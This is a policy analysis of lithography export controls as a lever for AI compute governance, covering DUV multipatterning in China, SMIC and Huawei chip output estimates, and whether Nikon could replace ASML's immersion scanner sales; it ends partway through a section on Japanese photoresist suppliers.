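# Nikon, Japan's DUV export controls and the limits on AI compute

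## Why do researchers treat lithography as a control point for AI?

Compute governance is the practice of steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing hardware it needs. Much of the public debate about it concerns chips, but a smaller body of work concerns the lithography machines that print them, because very few firms can build these machines and the leading firms are in the Netherlands and Japan. China cannot buy the most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. It can still buy some of the older type, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which both ASML and Japan's Nikon make.

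### From scanner to AI chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the cycle for a single layer. A deposition tool lays down a film, and a second tool coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A scanner then shines light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit pattern, and the light dissolves parts of the resist. Etching tools carve the pattern into the film, cleaning tools remove the debris, and the fab flattens the surface before starting the next layer. A chip may have dozens of layers. Chipmakers call each generation of the process a node and give it a name such as 7 nm, though the number no longer matches the size of any feature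 on the chip. Each new node packs roughly twice as many transistors into the same area.

Light limits how fine the pattern can be because it bends around details smaller than its wavelength and blurs their edges. The usual estimate for the narrowest line that one exposure can print is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. A dry DUV scanner with 193 nm light and an NA of 0.93 has a λ/NA of about 208 nm. Immersion DUV uses the same light but puts water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35 and lowers the ratio to 143 nm. EUV, with 13.5 nm light and an NA of 0.33, has a ratio of about 41 nm.

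A fab without EUV can still reach fine nodes by multipatterning, which builds one dense layer through several exposures or extra deposition and etching. According to Works in Progress' *How ASML took over the world*, one EUV pass can replace three or four such cycles on a 7 nm process.

Khan and colleagues give these types, makers and sales for 2019:

| Type | Light | Finest node | Makers | Sales |
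|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, krypton fluoride | 248 nm | 150 nm | ASML, Canon, Nikon, SMEE | $0.96 billion |
| DUV, argon fluoride, dry | 193 nm | 65 nm | ASML, Nikon, SMEE | $0.78 billion |
| DUV, argon fluoride, immersion | 193 nm, through water | 7 nm | ASML, Nikon | $5.8 billion |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 5 nm | ASML | $3.1 billion |

Chinese fabs were not yet using machines from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) to mass-produce chips. Nikon remains the only maker besides ASML with a record of commercial sales of immersion lithography machines outside China.

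AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, sit near the fine end of this scale. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reported that all of the most advanced AI chips contained parts printed with EUV. AI developers link thousands of these chips in data centres, so a shortage of scanners can eventually cause a shortage of computing power for AI.

### The general case for governing compute

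*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere, argues that governments can control compute more easily than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Compute also strongly affects what a model can do. When the paper came out, the amount that developers used to train notable systems had been doubling about every six months and had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

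Their claim that compute is governable rests on four properties. Compute is detectable because large AI clusters in 2024 held tens of thousands of chips, used up to dozens of megawatts of power and filled buildings the size of several football fields. They concede that a state could hide a cluster underground, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner runs there. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, which in their view strengthens the other three properties.

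Lithography matters to the argument because of that concentration. The summary lists design, EUV lithography and fabrication as examples of steps that a small number of actors dominate, and Section 3.B.4 gives details. Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends critically on EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, and a few firms dominate cloud computing. Newcomers cannot add supply quickly, because EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

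Sastry and colleagues do not mention DUV or Nikon in the body of their paper or its appendices. They mention Japan as the owner of the Fugaku supercomputer and a partner in the ITER fusion project, but not as a supplier of chipmaking equipment. They come closest to the subject in a footnote, where they report that some people think substitutes for EUV could produce high-end chips at a significant efficiency penalty.

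That gap matters because section 3.B.4 defines high-end chips as 7 nm and below, and immersion DUV reaches 7 nm. The paper mentions a Chinese-made 7 nm chip in a Huawei phone as a sign of growing self-reliance, but does not discuss which machines printed it. Two years later, in *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) judged it almost certain that China's several hundred DUV machines could print millions of high-end logic dies that year for Huawei's AI accelerators.

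According to an appendix on uranium, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. Some steps in the compute supply chain have only one supplier. EUV is one of them, so the Dutch government can cut off supply on its own. Immersion DUV is harder to control because it has two established suppliers, ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. That is still very few by nuclear standards, but either government could undo the other's ban by letting its own firm take the lost orders, a problem known as backfill.

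### CSET's case for including immersion scanners

CSET's researchers had counted immersion DUV as part of the chokepoint years earlier. A chokepoint is a step that few firms can perform, so withholding it blocks everything downstream. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) called lithography equipment, which Dutch and Japanese companies dominate, the primary chokepoint in China's AI chip supply chain. It ranked deposition, etching and process-control tools second, where American and Japanese firms lead. Khan argued that without allied equipment of both kinds, China's own fabs would eventually fall back to the 90 nm node at best. Leading AI chips typically need 16 nm or smaller.

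In the same brief, Khan forecast that China would very probably still have no competitive lithography industry ten years later, but called the analysis preliminary. Khan cited a shortage of skilled engineers, the difficulty of the technology and the advantages of incumbents, and put most weight on know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. The forecast is about China's ability to make scanners, so it could prove right even if China makes advanced chips in quantity on imported scanners.

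The 2019 brief made no firm recommendation on export controls, and warned of lost sales, firms moving abroad and Chinese retaliation. In January 2021, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) explicitly recommended that the Netherlands and Japan both control immersion scanners and, by default, refuse licences to sell them to Chinese fabs. These scanners were already on international control lists, but governments often granted the licences.

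Khan also suggested that Japan could restrict the most advanced resist-processing tools, or tracks, which coat and develop the photoresist. Japan is their key producer. If the Dutch refused to take part, Khan suggested that Japan and the United States could instead lead controls on other equipment, such as atomic layer etching, ion implantation and inspection tools. Khan preferred to start with lithography because each type of scanner serves a known range of nodes, and because a fab that cannot get the scanner has no reason to buy the rest of the production line.

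The effect of export controls depends on which generations of chipmaking equipment they cover. Khan compared the cost of the chips China could still obtain with that of 5 nm chips, then the state of the art. If allies withheld only the equipment for 5 nm and below, which in practice means EUV, China's remaining chips would cost less than twice as much. If the controls also covered equipment for 28 nm, where immersion scanners become indispensable, the chips would cost 13 times as much. Extending the controls to 45 nm would raise that to 25 times. These are rough estimates from 2021, but they explain why Khan treated an EUV-only policy as a fallback that might have too little effect. The Dutch government had blocked EUV sales to China in 2019, and Khan noted that Chinese fabs could still reach 7 nm.

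### Withholding machines and withholding chips

Export controls can stop a country from buying AI chips or the equipment to make them. According to Lawfare, one part of the American rules of October 2022 required licences for advanced chips and another covered manufacturing equipment. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommends that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan first bar exports of advanced equipment to China. China would then have to import its advanced chips, and the United States could work with South Korea and Taiwan to decide who in China gets them.

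Chip controls and equipment controls differ most in timing. Chip controls affect a buyer's next data centre, while a fab that cannot get new scanners can keep running the ones it has. It loses the ability to expand and, later, to replace old machines. Khan expected China's advanced capacity to freeze or shrink under equipment controls, but thought imported machines might take years to fall into disrepair. In early 2021, two years after the EUV refusal, China's most advanced production was a small amount of 14 nm, a node that does not require EUV, so the refusal had so far reduced its fabs' output very little.

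Equipment controls also limit only the chips a country makes itself, not those it buys abroad, smuggles in or rents through a foreign cloud service. Restricting access to those chips requires separate controls, but a ban on chips alone gives domestic fabs a captive market, which they can supply if they can still buy scanners.

Scanners are harder to smuggle than chips. Khan knew of no case of anyone diverting chipmaking equipment within China. The machines fill rooms, damage easily and usually need the maker's staff to install them. Stockpiling is the more obvious workaround, and Sastry and colleagues cite reports that China was amassing equipment ahead of expected controls. A machine ban is also less selective than a chip control. Officials can license chips for a hospital and refuse them to an army, as Khan wanted, but they cannot know which chips a scanner will help make over its working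 life.

### Reservations

Sastry and colleagues describe existing export controls without endorsing them, and they caution that control over compute concentrates power. The few countries that hold the supply chain gain a say over who else may develop AI, and governments gain a tool that a company could capture or an authoritarian state could use to entrench itself. Sastry and colleagues would limit controls to industrial-scale AI hardware and add legal safeguards. This addresses some of the concern about abuse within a country but does little about the power that supply-chain countries hold over others.

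Others think the controls came too early, and that keeping China reliant on supply chains that democracies dominate would have been wiser. Whether they are right depends partly on when AI becomes decisive. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, describes the sceptics' view that if the important advances are ten or more years away, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American firms revenue. Some of these sceptics still want tighter controls on equipment.

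The most common objection is that controls speed up the self-reliance they are meant to prevent. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that American restrictions have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace American chipmaking tools with domestic ones or those of third countries. Sastry and colleagues point out that if this leads to a wholly separate Chinese supply chain, outsiders will be less able to govern AI through compute.

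Their paper also records the reply, from the analyst Gregory Allen, that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. A second CSIS report, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, supports this reply by comparing chipmaking equipment with electric vehicles. China has done better in electric vehicles, and Tesla's Shanghai factory came to source more than 95% of its parts locally. The report attributes the difference to the greater complexity of chipmaking equipment, not to the absence of export controls on electric vehicles.

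The reply is stronger for chips than for scanners. According to Khan's 2021 account, China was spending about $15 billion a year on semiconductor subsidies well before the American rules. But of an initial $12.7 billion, 65% went to fabs and only 8% to equipment and materials combined. Beijing was paying for the ability to make chips, largely on foreign machines, and controls on those machines gave it a new reason to fund scanners too. Khan anticipated this and gave it as one reason to restrict other tools at the same time, since China could respond to a ban on lithography alone by spending billions of dollars a year to close that one gap.

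## How far does DUV multipatterning weaken the controls?

Chinese fabs have been making 7 nm chips without EUV since 2022. How far that weakens the controls depends on how many chips they can make this way, what the chips cost, and whether the method works at finer nodes.

### Printing below the resolution limit

The densest parts of a chip are rows of parallel lines. Engineers describe them by their pitch, the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next, and half the pitch is roughly the width of one line. The resolution formula, k₁ × λ / NA, gives the smallest half-pitch a single exposure can print. For immersion DUV at the limit of k₁ = 0.25, that is about 36 nm, or a pitch of about 71 nm. Real machines come close to this limit. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* gives a resolution of 38 nm for ASML's two best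 immersion models.

Advanced chips need finer lines than that. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 article from a chip research firm, the tightest metal wiring has a pitch of 64 nm in TSMC's 16 nm process, 40 nm in its 7 nm process and 28 nm in its 5 nm process. A single immersion exposure cannot print any of them. The usual way round the limit is self-aligned double patterning, which works as follows:

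1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch it can manage, and an etching tool carves them into a temporary layer. These temporary lines are called mandrels.
2. A deposition tool coats the mandrels with a thin, even film that covers their tops and sides.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves a thin wall, called a spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
4. A further etch removes the mandrels. Two spacers now stand where the scanner printed one line, so the pitch has halved.
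5. The fab uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer underneath.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the cycle of coating and etching, using the first set of spacers as the pattern for new mandrels, so each printed line becomes four.

To make a 40 nm pitch by doubling, the scanner has to print an 80 nm pitch, which needs a k₁ of 0.28. That is possible but very tight, and SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC and China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, both used quadruple patterning to reach 7 nm without EUV. Doubling cannot produce the 28 nm pitch of a 5 nm process, because k₁ would have to be 0.20. With quadrupling, the scanner needs to print a pitch of 4 × 28 = 112 nm. The half-pitch is then 56 nm, and k₁ = 56 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.39, well above the limit.

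The same arithmetic applies to older machines. SemiAnalysis calculated that a dry DUV scanner could produce the 40 nm pitch of a 7 nm process by quadruple patterning, at a k₁ of 0.385. If so, even a complete ban on immersion scanners would leave a slower and more expensive route to 7 nm. But SemiAnalysis gives no example of a fab that has taken this route, and the formula covers only whether a scanner can resolve the lines, not whether a fab can place them accurately on thousands of consecutive wafers.

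### What the extra steps cost

Spacers are "self-aligned" because the thickness of the film sets the distance between them, so a scanner's aiming error does not push neighbouring lines together. SemiAnalysis describes quadruple patterning as four layers of lithography that the fab must align, which is a little misleading because the extra lines come from the spacers, not from extra exposures. Spacers produce only long parallel lines, so the fab must then use further exposures to cut them into a working circuit. Alignment becomes a problem at this stage, because each exposure must hit the right line and miss those beside it.

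Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment "overlay". ASML's NXT:2100i, one of its best immersion scanners, has an overlay of about 1.3 nm when different machines print the two layers, according to Tom's Hardware. At a 28 nm pitch, a line is about 14 nm wide, so a 1.3 nm error is about 9% of its width. The older models that China can still buy are less accurate. Uneven film adds a separate error because it makes some gaps wider than others.

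Extra exposures also take up scanner time. Fedasiuk and Torres, writing for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, estimate that a modern 7 nm chip requires more than 80 lithography steps. About a dozen of the most critical layers each need two to four passes through an immersion scanner. They estimate that Chinese fabs therefore need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV.

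Multipatterning lowers yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because each added step can ruin a chip. If a process had 40 extra steps and each ruined 1% of the remaining chips, only 67% would survive all 40. For SMIC's planned 5 nm process, Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% and costs 40–50% above TSMC's. Both figures come from a press report in March 2025, when SMIC was still developing the process, so they are weak evidence of its performance today. If the extra 40–50% is the cost per wafer, the difference per working chip would be larger. With yields of 20% at SMIC and, for example, 60% at TSMC, each working SMIC chip would cost more than four times as much.

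A government that wants the chips badly enough can pay the extra cost of multipatterning. SemiAnalysis estimated that doubling the lithography cost of a 14 nm-class process would raise the cost of a wafer by only about 19%, because lithography is a modest part of the total. But this extra cost grows at finer nodes. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, judged that the cost and yield problems of DUV multipatterning become increasingly hard to bear below 7 nm. Experts quoted in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubted that going beyond the 5 nm class would make economic sense.

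Multipatterning has one advantage for China, which is that it moves much of the work from the scanner to deposition and etching tools. In *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), CSET found that Chinese toolmakers were steadily gaining market share in both, though lithography remained one of their weakest segments.

### SMIC's chips and TSMC's

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022, and analysts found one of its 7 nm chips in a Huawei phone the following year. Huawei also designs the Ascend AI accelerators, the products that matter most for AI compute.

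Sales of Huawei's Ascend accelerators are a poor guide to what SMIC can make. Fedasiuk and Torres put Huawei's reported shipments for 2025 at 800,000 accelerators, but their source is an article from April 2025, so the number must have been a forecast. More importantly, they write that most of these accelerators used TSMC wafers that China had imported before American sanctions took effect. If so, SMIC made the logic dies, which do the computing, for fewer than half of them.

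Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. This may not be double its 2025 output, since some Ascend models combine two dies in one accelerator. But Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies is running out, so SMIC would have to at least double its production of AI dies to keep Huawei's total steady.

Accounts of SMIC's most advanced node differ slightly. In June 2026, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* put China's frontier at 7 nm. Four months later, Stokel-Walker described Chinese fabs as approaching the 5 nm class. Both can be right, because node names are imprecise and a fab can make some chips on a new process long before it can make them in volume. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* reported that SMIC was expanding its Beijing plants for 7 nm and 14 nm chips, which suggests most near-term growth will be at those nodes.

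All of this production has relied on DUV. However, *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli et al., 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. A single machine might help engineers trying to copy it, but would add little to China's chip output.

### Could China's scanners print 1.6 million dies?

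*DUV Immersion Lithography* (2026), a study by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, counted 343 immersion scanners in China. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in the field, estimates that 350 are in operation. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reports that 270 of the 343 are ASML machines that can produce 7 nm chips. That leaves 73 for Nikon, any other maker and ASML's less capable models, so Nikon's share is at most about a fifth.

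Many of China's immersion scanners arrived recently. Fedasiuk and Torres assume that 70% of the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped worldwide in 2024 went to China, which gives about 90. The 70% comes from CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, and is a share of sales, which may not match the share of machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP also found, in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, that a majority of ASML's immersion systems went to China that year. A bare majority would be about 65 machines. Chinese firms could buy so many because the rules barred sales to particular fabs, not to the whole country.

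Fedasiuk and Torres assume that each machine makes 2.4 million passes a year, where one pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. This is 275 wafers an hour without stopping. The 90 machines together would make about 216 million passes, which Fedasiuk and Torres convert into "several million" 7 nm wafers a year. That estimate seems too high, because three million wafers would leave only 72 passes for each, even if the machines never stopped for maintenance.

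Their narrower claim, that China has enough scanners for Huawei's 1.6 million dies, is much safer. The table shows the calculation under two sets of assumptions. The harsh case starts with their 80 steps, counts four passes for a dozen of them, and rounds the total up to 120 passes. It assumes that immersion scanners do every pass, although fabs print the coarser layers on cheaper machines. Both cases assume dies of about 858 mm², the largest that a scanner can expose at once, with roughly 60 per wafer.

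| | Harsh case | Mild case |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion passes per wafer | 120 | 60 |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 60 |
| Yield | 20% | 50% |
| Passes achieved, as a share of 2.4 million | 50% | 70% |
| Wafers needed for 1.6 million working dies | 133,000 | 53,000 |
| Scanners needed | 13 | 2 |

Even in the harsh case, Huawei's target would occupy about 13 scanners, or one in seven of those bought in 2024. If the yield fell to 5%, the target would take 53. SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion in early 2023. It counted more than a hundred DUV machines at SMIC alone and thought they could support well over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm if SMIC gave up its other products. Under the harsh assumptions, a hundred machines could support about 83,000 a month.

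### What holds output back

If scanners were the binding limit, SMIC should already be making far more AI chips. One reason it isn't is that the scanners are spread across many companies and products. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC own some, and others print phone processors or cheaper chips for cars and appliances. A fab also needs measuring, etching and deposition tools good enough for 7 nm, and export controls cover many of these.

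Low yield probably limits SMIC's output more than the number of machines does. A fab that raised its yield from 20% to 40% would double its output of working chips without buying another scanner. The lack of EUV does hold SMIC back here, because multipatterning is one reason its yields are low.

Besides logic dies, an accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and packaging, which joins the parts together. Fedasiuk and Torres name logic, memory and packaging as China's three bottlenecks and consider logic the most serious. But the September 2025 SemiAnalysis report that they cite on Huawei's TSMC wafers has "HBM Is the Bottleneck" in its title. A memory shortage would fit their arithmetic better, because it would explain how a country with spare scanners could still be short of accelerators. The evidence on packaging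 is thinner. Tavenner found that Chinese firms lost some market share in assembly, test and packaging tools in 2025, but Chinese packaging plants can use foreign tools.

Scanners would become the limit if production grew enough. Under the harsh assumptions, all 270 ASML machines capable of 7 nm production could print about 32 million working AI dies a year, 20 times Huawei's target, if they made nothing else. Actual output would be lower because China will keep making memory and phone chips. If a quarter of the machines went to AI, the maximum would be about 8 million. Another year of imports like 2024's would raise the 32 million maximum by about 11 million, so continued sales matter a good deal for the early 2030s even if they make little difference to 2026.

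China can also raise the ceiling without importing more scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, describes fabs buying better wafer stages, sensors and optical parts through secondary channels and fitting them to scanners they already own. Chinese-made scanners would have a larger effect, and The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that production had started. Delays at local suppliers have held back output this year, according to Tom's Hardware, and some critical parts still come from Japan.

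Forecasters disagree on how soon these machines could print 7 nm chips at commercial scale. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based one estimate on ASML's history. It judged China's 2025 prototype to be about as advanced as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML and its customers took 8 to 11 years to get from those machines to 7 nm, and the same pace would get China there in 2033–2036. A second method, which compares the two industries from their beginnings, gives 2032–2038. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. AI Futures Project says China could move faster than ASML did, because it can study imported scanners and hire people who have built them. But a forecast based on one company's history could be too early or too late.

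### Did the controls fail?

People who think the controls failed point out that SMIC reached 7 nm on machines it bought legally, even though the EUV ban was supposed to keep China from making advanced chips. Fedasiuk and Torres add that Chinese production is growing faster than American officials expected.

The case that the controls worked rests on quantity and cost. By Fedasiuk and Torres's own figures, China has only 1–2% of the US-led chip industry's capacity. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips, so each Chinese die also does less computing for its size and power. @lithos_graphein expects this gap to keep widening until the chips China can make with its present machines are obsolete, and concludes that Washington benefits as time passes. That conclusion may be too optimistic, because AI developers can partly make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together,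 if they have the electricity, and China's existing machines could print many more chips than they do now.

For AI, the controls are better judged by how many chips China can make than by whether it can make a good one, because a developer needs thousands. By that measure the controls have worked so far, mainly because the ban on EUV keeps SMIC's costs high and its yields low, and probably because memory is in short supply. The limits on DUV have done much less. While they were in force, Chinese firms bought several times as many immersion scanners in a single year as Huawei's 2026 target requires.

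## How much do Nikon and Japan's other suppliers matter?

Nikon delivered the first DUV machine to chipmakers in 1988, according to AI Futures Project. FACTA, a Japanese business monthly, wrote in *凋落「ニコン」が縮小均衡路線／新製品で「オーク製作所」を狙い撃ち* (2026) that Nikon had the largest share of the world lithography market before ASML overtook it. ASML shipped the first immersion scanner in 2004, and Nikon's share shrank steadily through the 2010s, as van Gerven reported in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (2026). Nikon also tried to develop EUV but never made it work commercially, while Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML's version.

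Intel remained Nikon's main customer for immersion scanners. Nikon presented results with Intel's engineers in 2012, and Intel gave it a supplier award in March 2024. Intel's orders kept Nikon in the business but made its sales depend on Intel's plans for new fabs.

### What Nikon sells now

Nikon's *Reference Data* gives the number of chipmaking scanners it sells, including refurbished ones. Its financial years end in March.

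| Type | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 4 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dry DUV, 193 nm | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| DUV, 248 nm | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| i-line (365 nm, older than DUV) and other | 27 | 23 | 18 | 20 | 17 |

Nikon had planned to sell three immersion scanners in the year to March 2026. It postponed those sales to the following year, when it also hoped to sell others then under negotiation (*Q&A of Financial Results for the 2nd Quarter*, 2025). Its forecast for that year is still only three, so Nikon apparently did not expect those negotiations to lead to deliveries by March 2027.

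Nikon's chief executive, Yasuhiro Ohmura, sounded more hopeful in mid-2026. According to van Gerven, Ohmura said talks with major chipmakers were close to producing orders, and that Nikon could undercut ASML because Nikon makes many of its own parts. Nikon also plans to have a prototype of a new immersion scanner at a chipmaker by 2027. It needs the orders because its Precision Equipment division, which makes scanners for chips and display panels, lost ¥4.5 billion in the year to March 2026. Nikon's *Notice Regarding the Revision of the Consolidated Financial Forecast* (2026) raised the division's profit outlook in October, but the improvement it describes came from servicing.

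Nikon's sales in China were about ¥170 billion that year, or 25% of its revenue. That figure covers all its products, including cameras and microscopes, so it can't be used to work out how many immersion scanners Nikon sold there. Nikon made at most about a fifth of the immersion scanners already in China.

Published estimates of ASML's share of the immersion market range from about 90% to 98.7%. The higher figure, which AI Futures Project cites, is the research firm TechInsights' estimate for 2024. Nikon sells so few machines that the choice of year could explain most of the difference. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners in 2024. Nikon sold 11 in the financial year to March 2024 and three in the next. ASML's share is 92% using Nikon's first figure and 98% using the second, which covers more of 2024. The higher estimate is the better guide to the present market because Nikon sold no immersion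 scanners in the year to March 2026.

### Could Nikon replace ASML in China?

If the Netherlands barred ASML from selling immersion scanners to China and Japan let Nikon sell its own freely, Nikon would have to supply about 90 machines a year to match ASML's 2024 sales there. That figure assumes that China took 70% of ASML's immersion scanners that year, and the Select Committee on the CCP gives the same percentage by number of machines. China's share was 26% in 2022 and 45% in 2023, so the 2024 figure may overstate what Chinese fabs would need in an ordinary year.

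The table compares four levels of Nikon output with those 90 machines. The last column uses the harsh assumptions from the earlier Huawei calculation. Under those assumptions, one scanner prints enough wafers for about 120,000 working AI dies a year.

| Nikon's yearly supply to China | Machines | Share of 90 | AI dies a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in its forecast for the year to March 2027 | 3 | 3% | 0.4 million |
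| Everything from its best recent year | 11 | 12% | 1.3 million |
| Twice its best recent year | 22 | 24% | 2.6 million |
| As many as all the new chipmaking scanners it sold in that year | 31 | 34% | 3.7 million |

The assumption in the last row is very generous, because most of the machines Nikon sells are i-line models, which are much simpler to build. Nikon's capacity for immersion scanners is hard to judge from sales alone, but the division has not been preparing for a surge in demand. It wrote down its fixed assets by ¥7.8 billion one year and ¥5.7 billion the next, and Nikon reported delays in installing some of the scanners it had sold.

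A ban on ASML could change that, because Chinese fabs would offer Nikon's loss-making division far more orders than it has now, perhaps paid in advance. Nikon already plans to spend ¥360 billion on growth by fiscal 2030, and Adnkronos' *Nikon to Focus Investment on Semiconductor Business* (2026) quotes Ohmura as saying that chip lithography will get a large part of it. But lenses and stages this precise are slow to make, and new production lines would take years to build.

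Nikon might also find buyers elsewhere. Customers want more machines than ASML can supply in 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026), and some may turn to Nikon. A ban would make this less likely, though, because it would free dozens of ASML's machines for customers outside China.

Nikon could replace only a small part of ASML's sales to China in the first few years. This is less reassuring for AI than for the chip industry as a whole, because eleven scanners could print 1.3 million AI dies a year, about 80% of Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million. Each further year of sales would add capacity for another 1.3 million dies a year. James (2026) estimates in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China's own lithography industry produces five machines a year, about half as many. For now the extra machines would add little, because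 low yields and scarce memory limit Chinese production more than a lack of scanners does. They would matter once Chinese fabs were using their existing machines at full capacity or could no longer keep them running.

### Why advanced fabs stay with ASML

@lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous lithographer, argued in November 2026 that Nikon's scanners match ASML's but cannot get into advanced fabs. Published specifications support most of the claim that the scanners match. According to Nikon's *Lineup*, its best immersion scanner, the NSR-S636E, has a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of 38 nm, and exposes at least 280 wafers an hour. ASML's best immersion models have the same resolution. Nikon markets the scanner for a chip's critical layers in its *ArF Immersion Scanner* brochure, which also says that Japanese law controls its export.

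Nikon falls behind ASML on overlay. Two S636E machines align their layers to within 2.1 nm, compared with about 1.3 nm for ASML's NXT:2100i. The tightest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide, so these errors are roughly 10% and 6% of a wire's width. Nikon's larger error would probably reduce yield somewhat, but it should not rule out 7 nm work. The Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese fabs can make 7 nm chips in volume on ASML's less advanced NXT:1980i.

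The second half of @lithos_graphein's claim has more to do with the machines a fab already owns. Nikon's 2.1 nm figure describes how well one S636E matches another. In a fab full of ASML scanners, a Nikon machine would have to print over layers that an ASML machine had exposed. Every lens distorts the image slightly. Much of the distortion cancels out if the same machine prints both layers, but two different designs distort the image in different ways.

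In 2012, Nikon reported that one of its S621D immersion scanners could align two layers to within 1.9 nm. When a different Nikon model printed the first layer and the S621D printed the second, Nikon measured an error of up to 4.7 nm, even though it made both machines and its engineers could adjust either one. Modern scanners correct for much more of this error, but van Gerven still considers alignment to ASML's layers a hard problem for Nikon.

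Canon faces the same obstacle with a new 248 nm scanner. 王 (2026) writes in *佳能新光刻机，挑战ASML？* that ASML's 248 nm and immersion machines have wafer stages and other hardware in common, so a fab that buys both from ASML saves on matching and validation. To bring in another maker's scanner, engineers must measure the mismatch on each layer, program corrections, sometimes change the photomasks, and run test wafers until the yield recovers. A lower scanner price may not cover the cost of this work, particularly if the fab loses weeks of output from an expensive production line.

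But this applies only to fabs that can choose ASML. A Chinese fab that could no longer buy from ASML would weigh the work of requalifying its process against getting no new scanner at all. It could fill a new production line with Nikon machines, which would only have to match each other, or use them for less demanding layers and keep its ASML scanners for the hardest ones. Lock-in would therefore slow backfill but not prevent it, and Nikon's small output is the more dependable limit.

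### Dry and older scanners

All 27 chipmaking scanners that Nikon sold in the year to March 2026 were dry DUV or older types, which it can sell in China under the export rules. Nikon has kept developing them, launching a dry 193 nm scanner, the NSR-S333F, for logic, memory and image sensors on the S636E's platform (Nikon, 2025). Canon is returning to this market with its first dry 193 nm scanner in 24 years, which has a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay of 4 nm, according to 快科技's *时隔24年重返DUV光刻机市场！佳能新机精度4nm* (2026).

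Scanners like these are poorly suited to the finest layers of an AI chip. Even if quadruple patterning let a dry scanner reach the line spacing of a 7 nm process, as SemiAnalysis calculated it could, an overlay error of 4 nm could make the cuts miss by a fifth of a wire's width.

They are more useful for the chip's many less demanding layers. When a fab prints coarse layers on a dry scanner, its immersion scanners have more time for the fine ones. Older scanners also print many layers of memory chips. In fiscal 2027, Nikon plans to launch a machine for assembling high-performance chips, a stage that may be one of China's bottlenecks for AI accelerators. Even so, Nikon's contribution in these areas is small and easy to replace. China took 64% of ASML's dry scanners in 2024, and FACTA reports that Nikon trails Canon in packaging equipment.

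### Resist, coater/developers and lasers

Japanese companies are much stronger in the materials and equipment used alongside a scanner. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm are the leading makers of photoresist, and common industry estimates put Japanese firms' share of the market for advanced types at around 90%. In a modern DUV resist, the scanner's light releases small amounts of acid. When the fab bakes the wafer, the acid makes the exposed areas soluble, and a developer fluid then washes them away, leaving the pattern that the etching tools follow.

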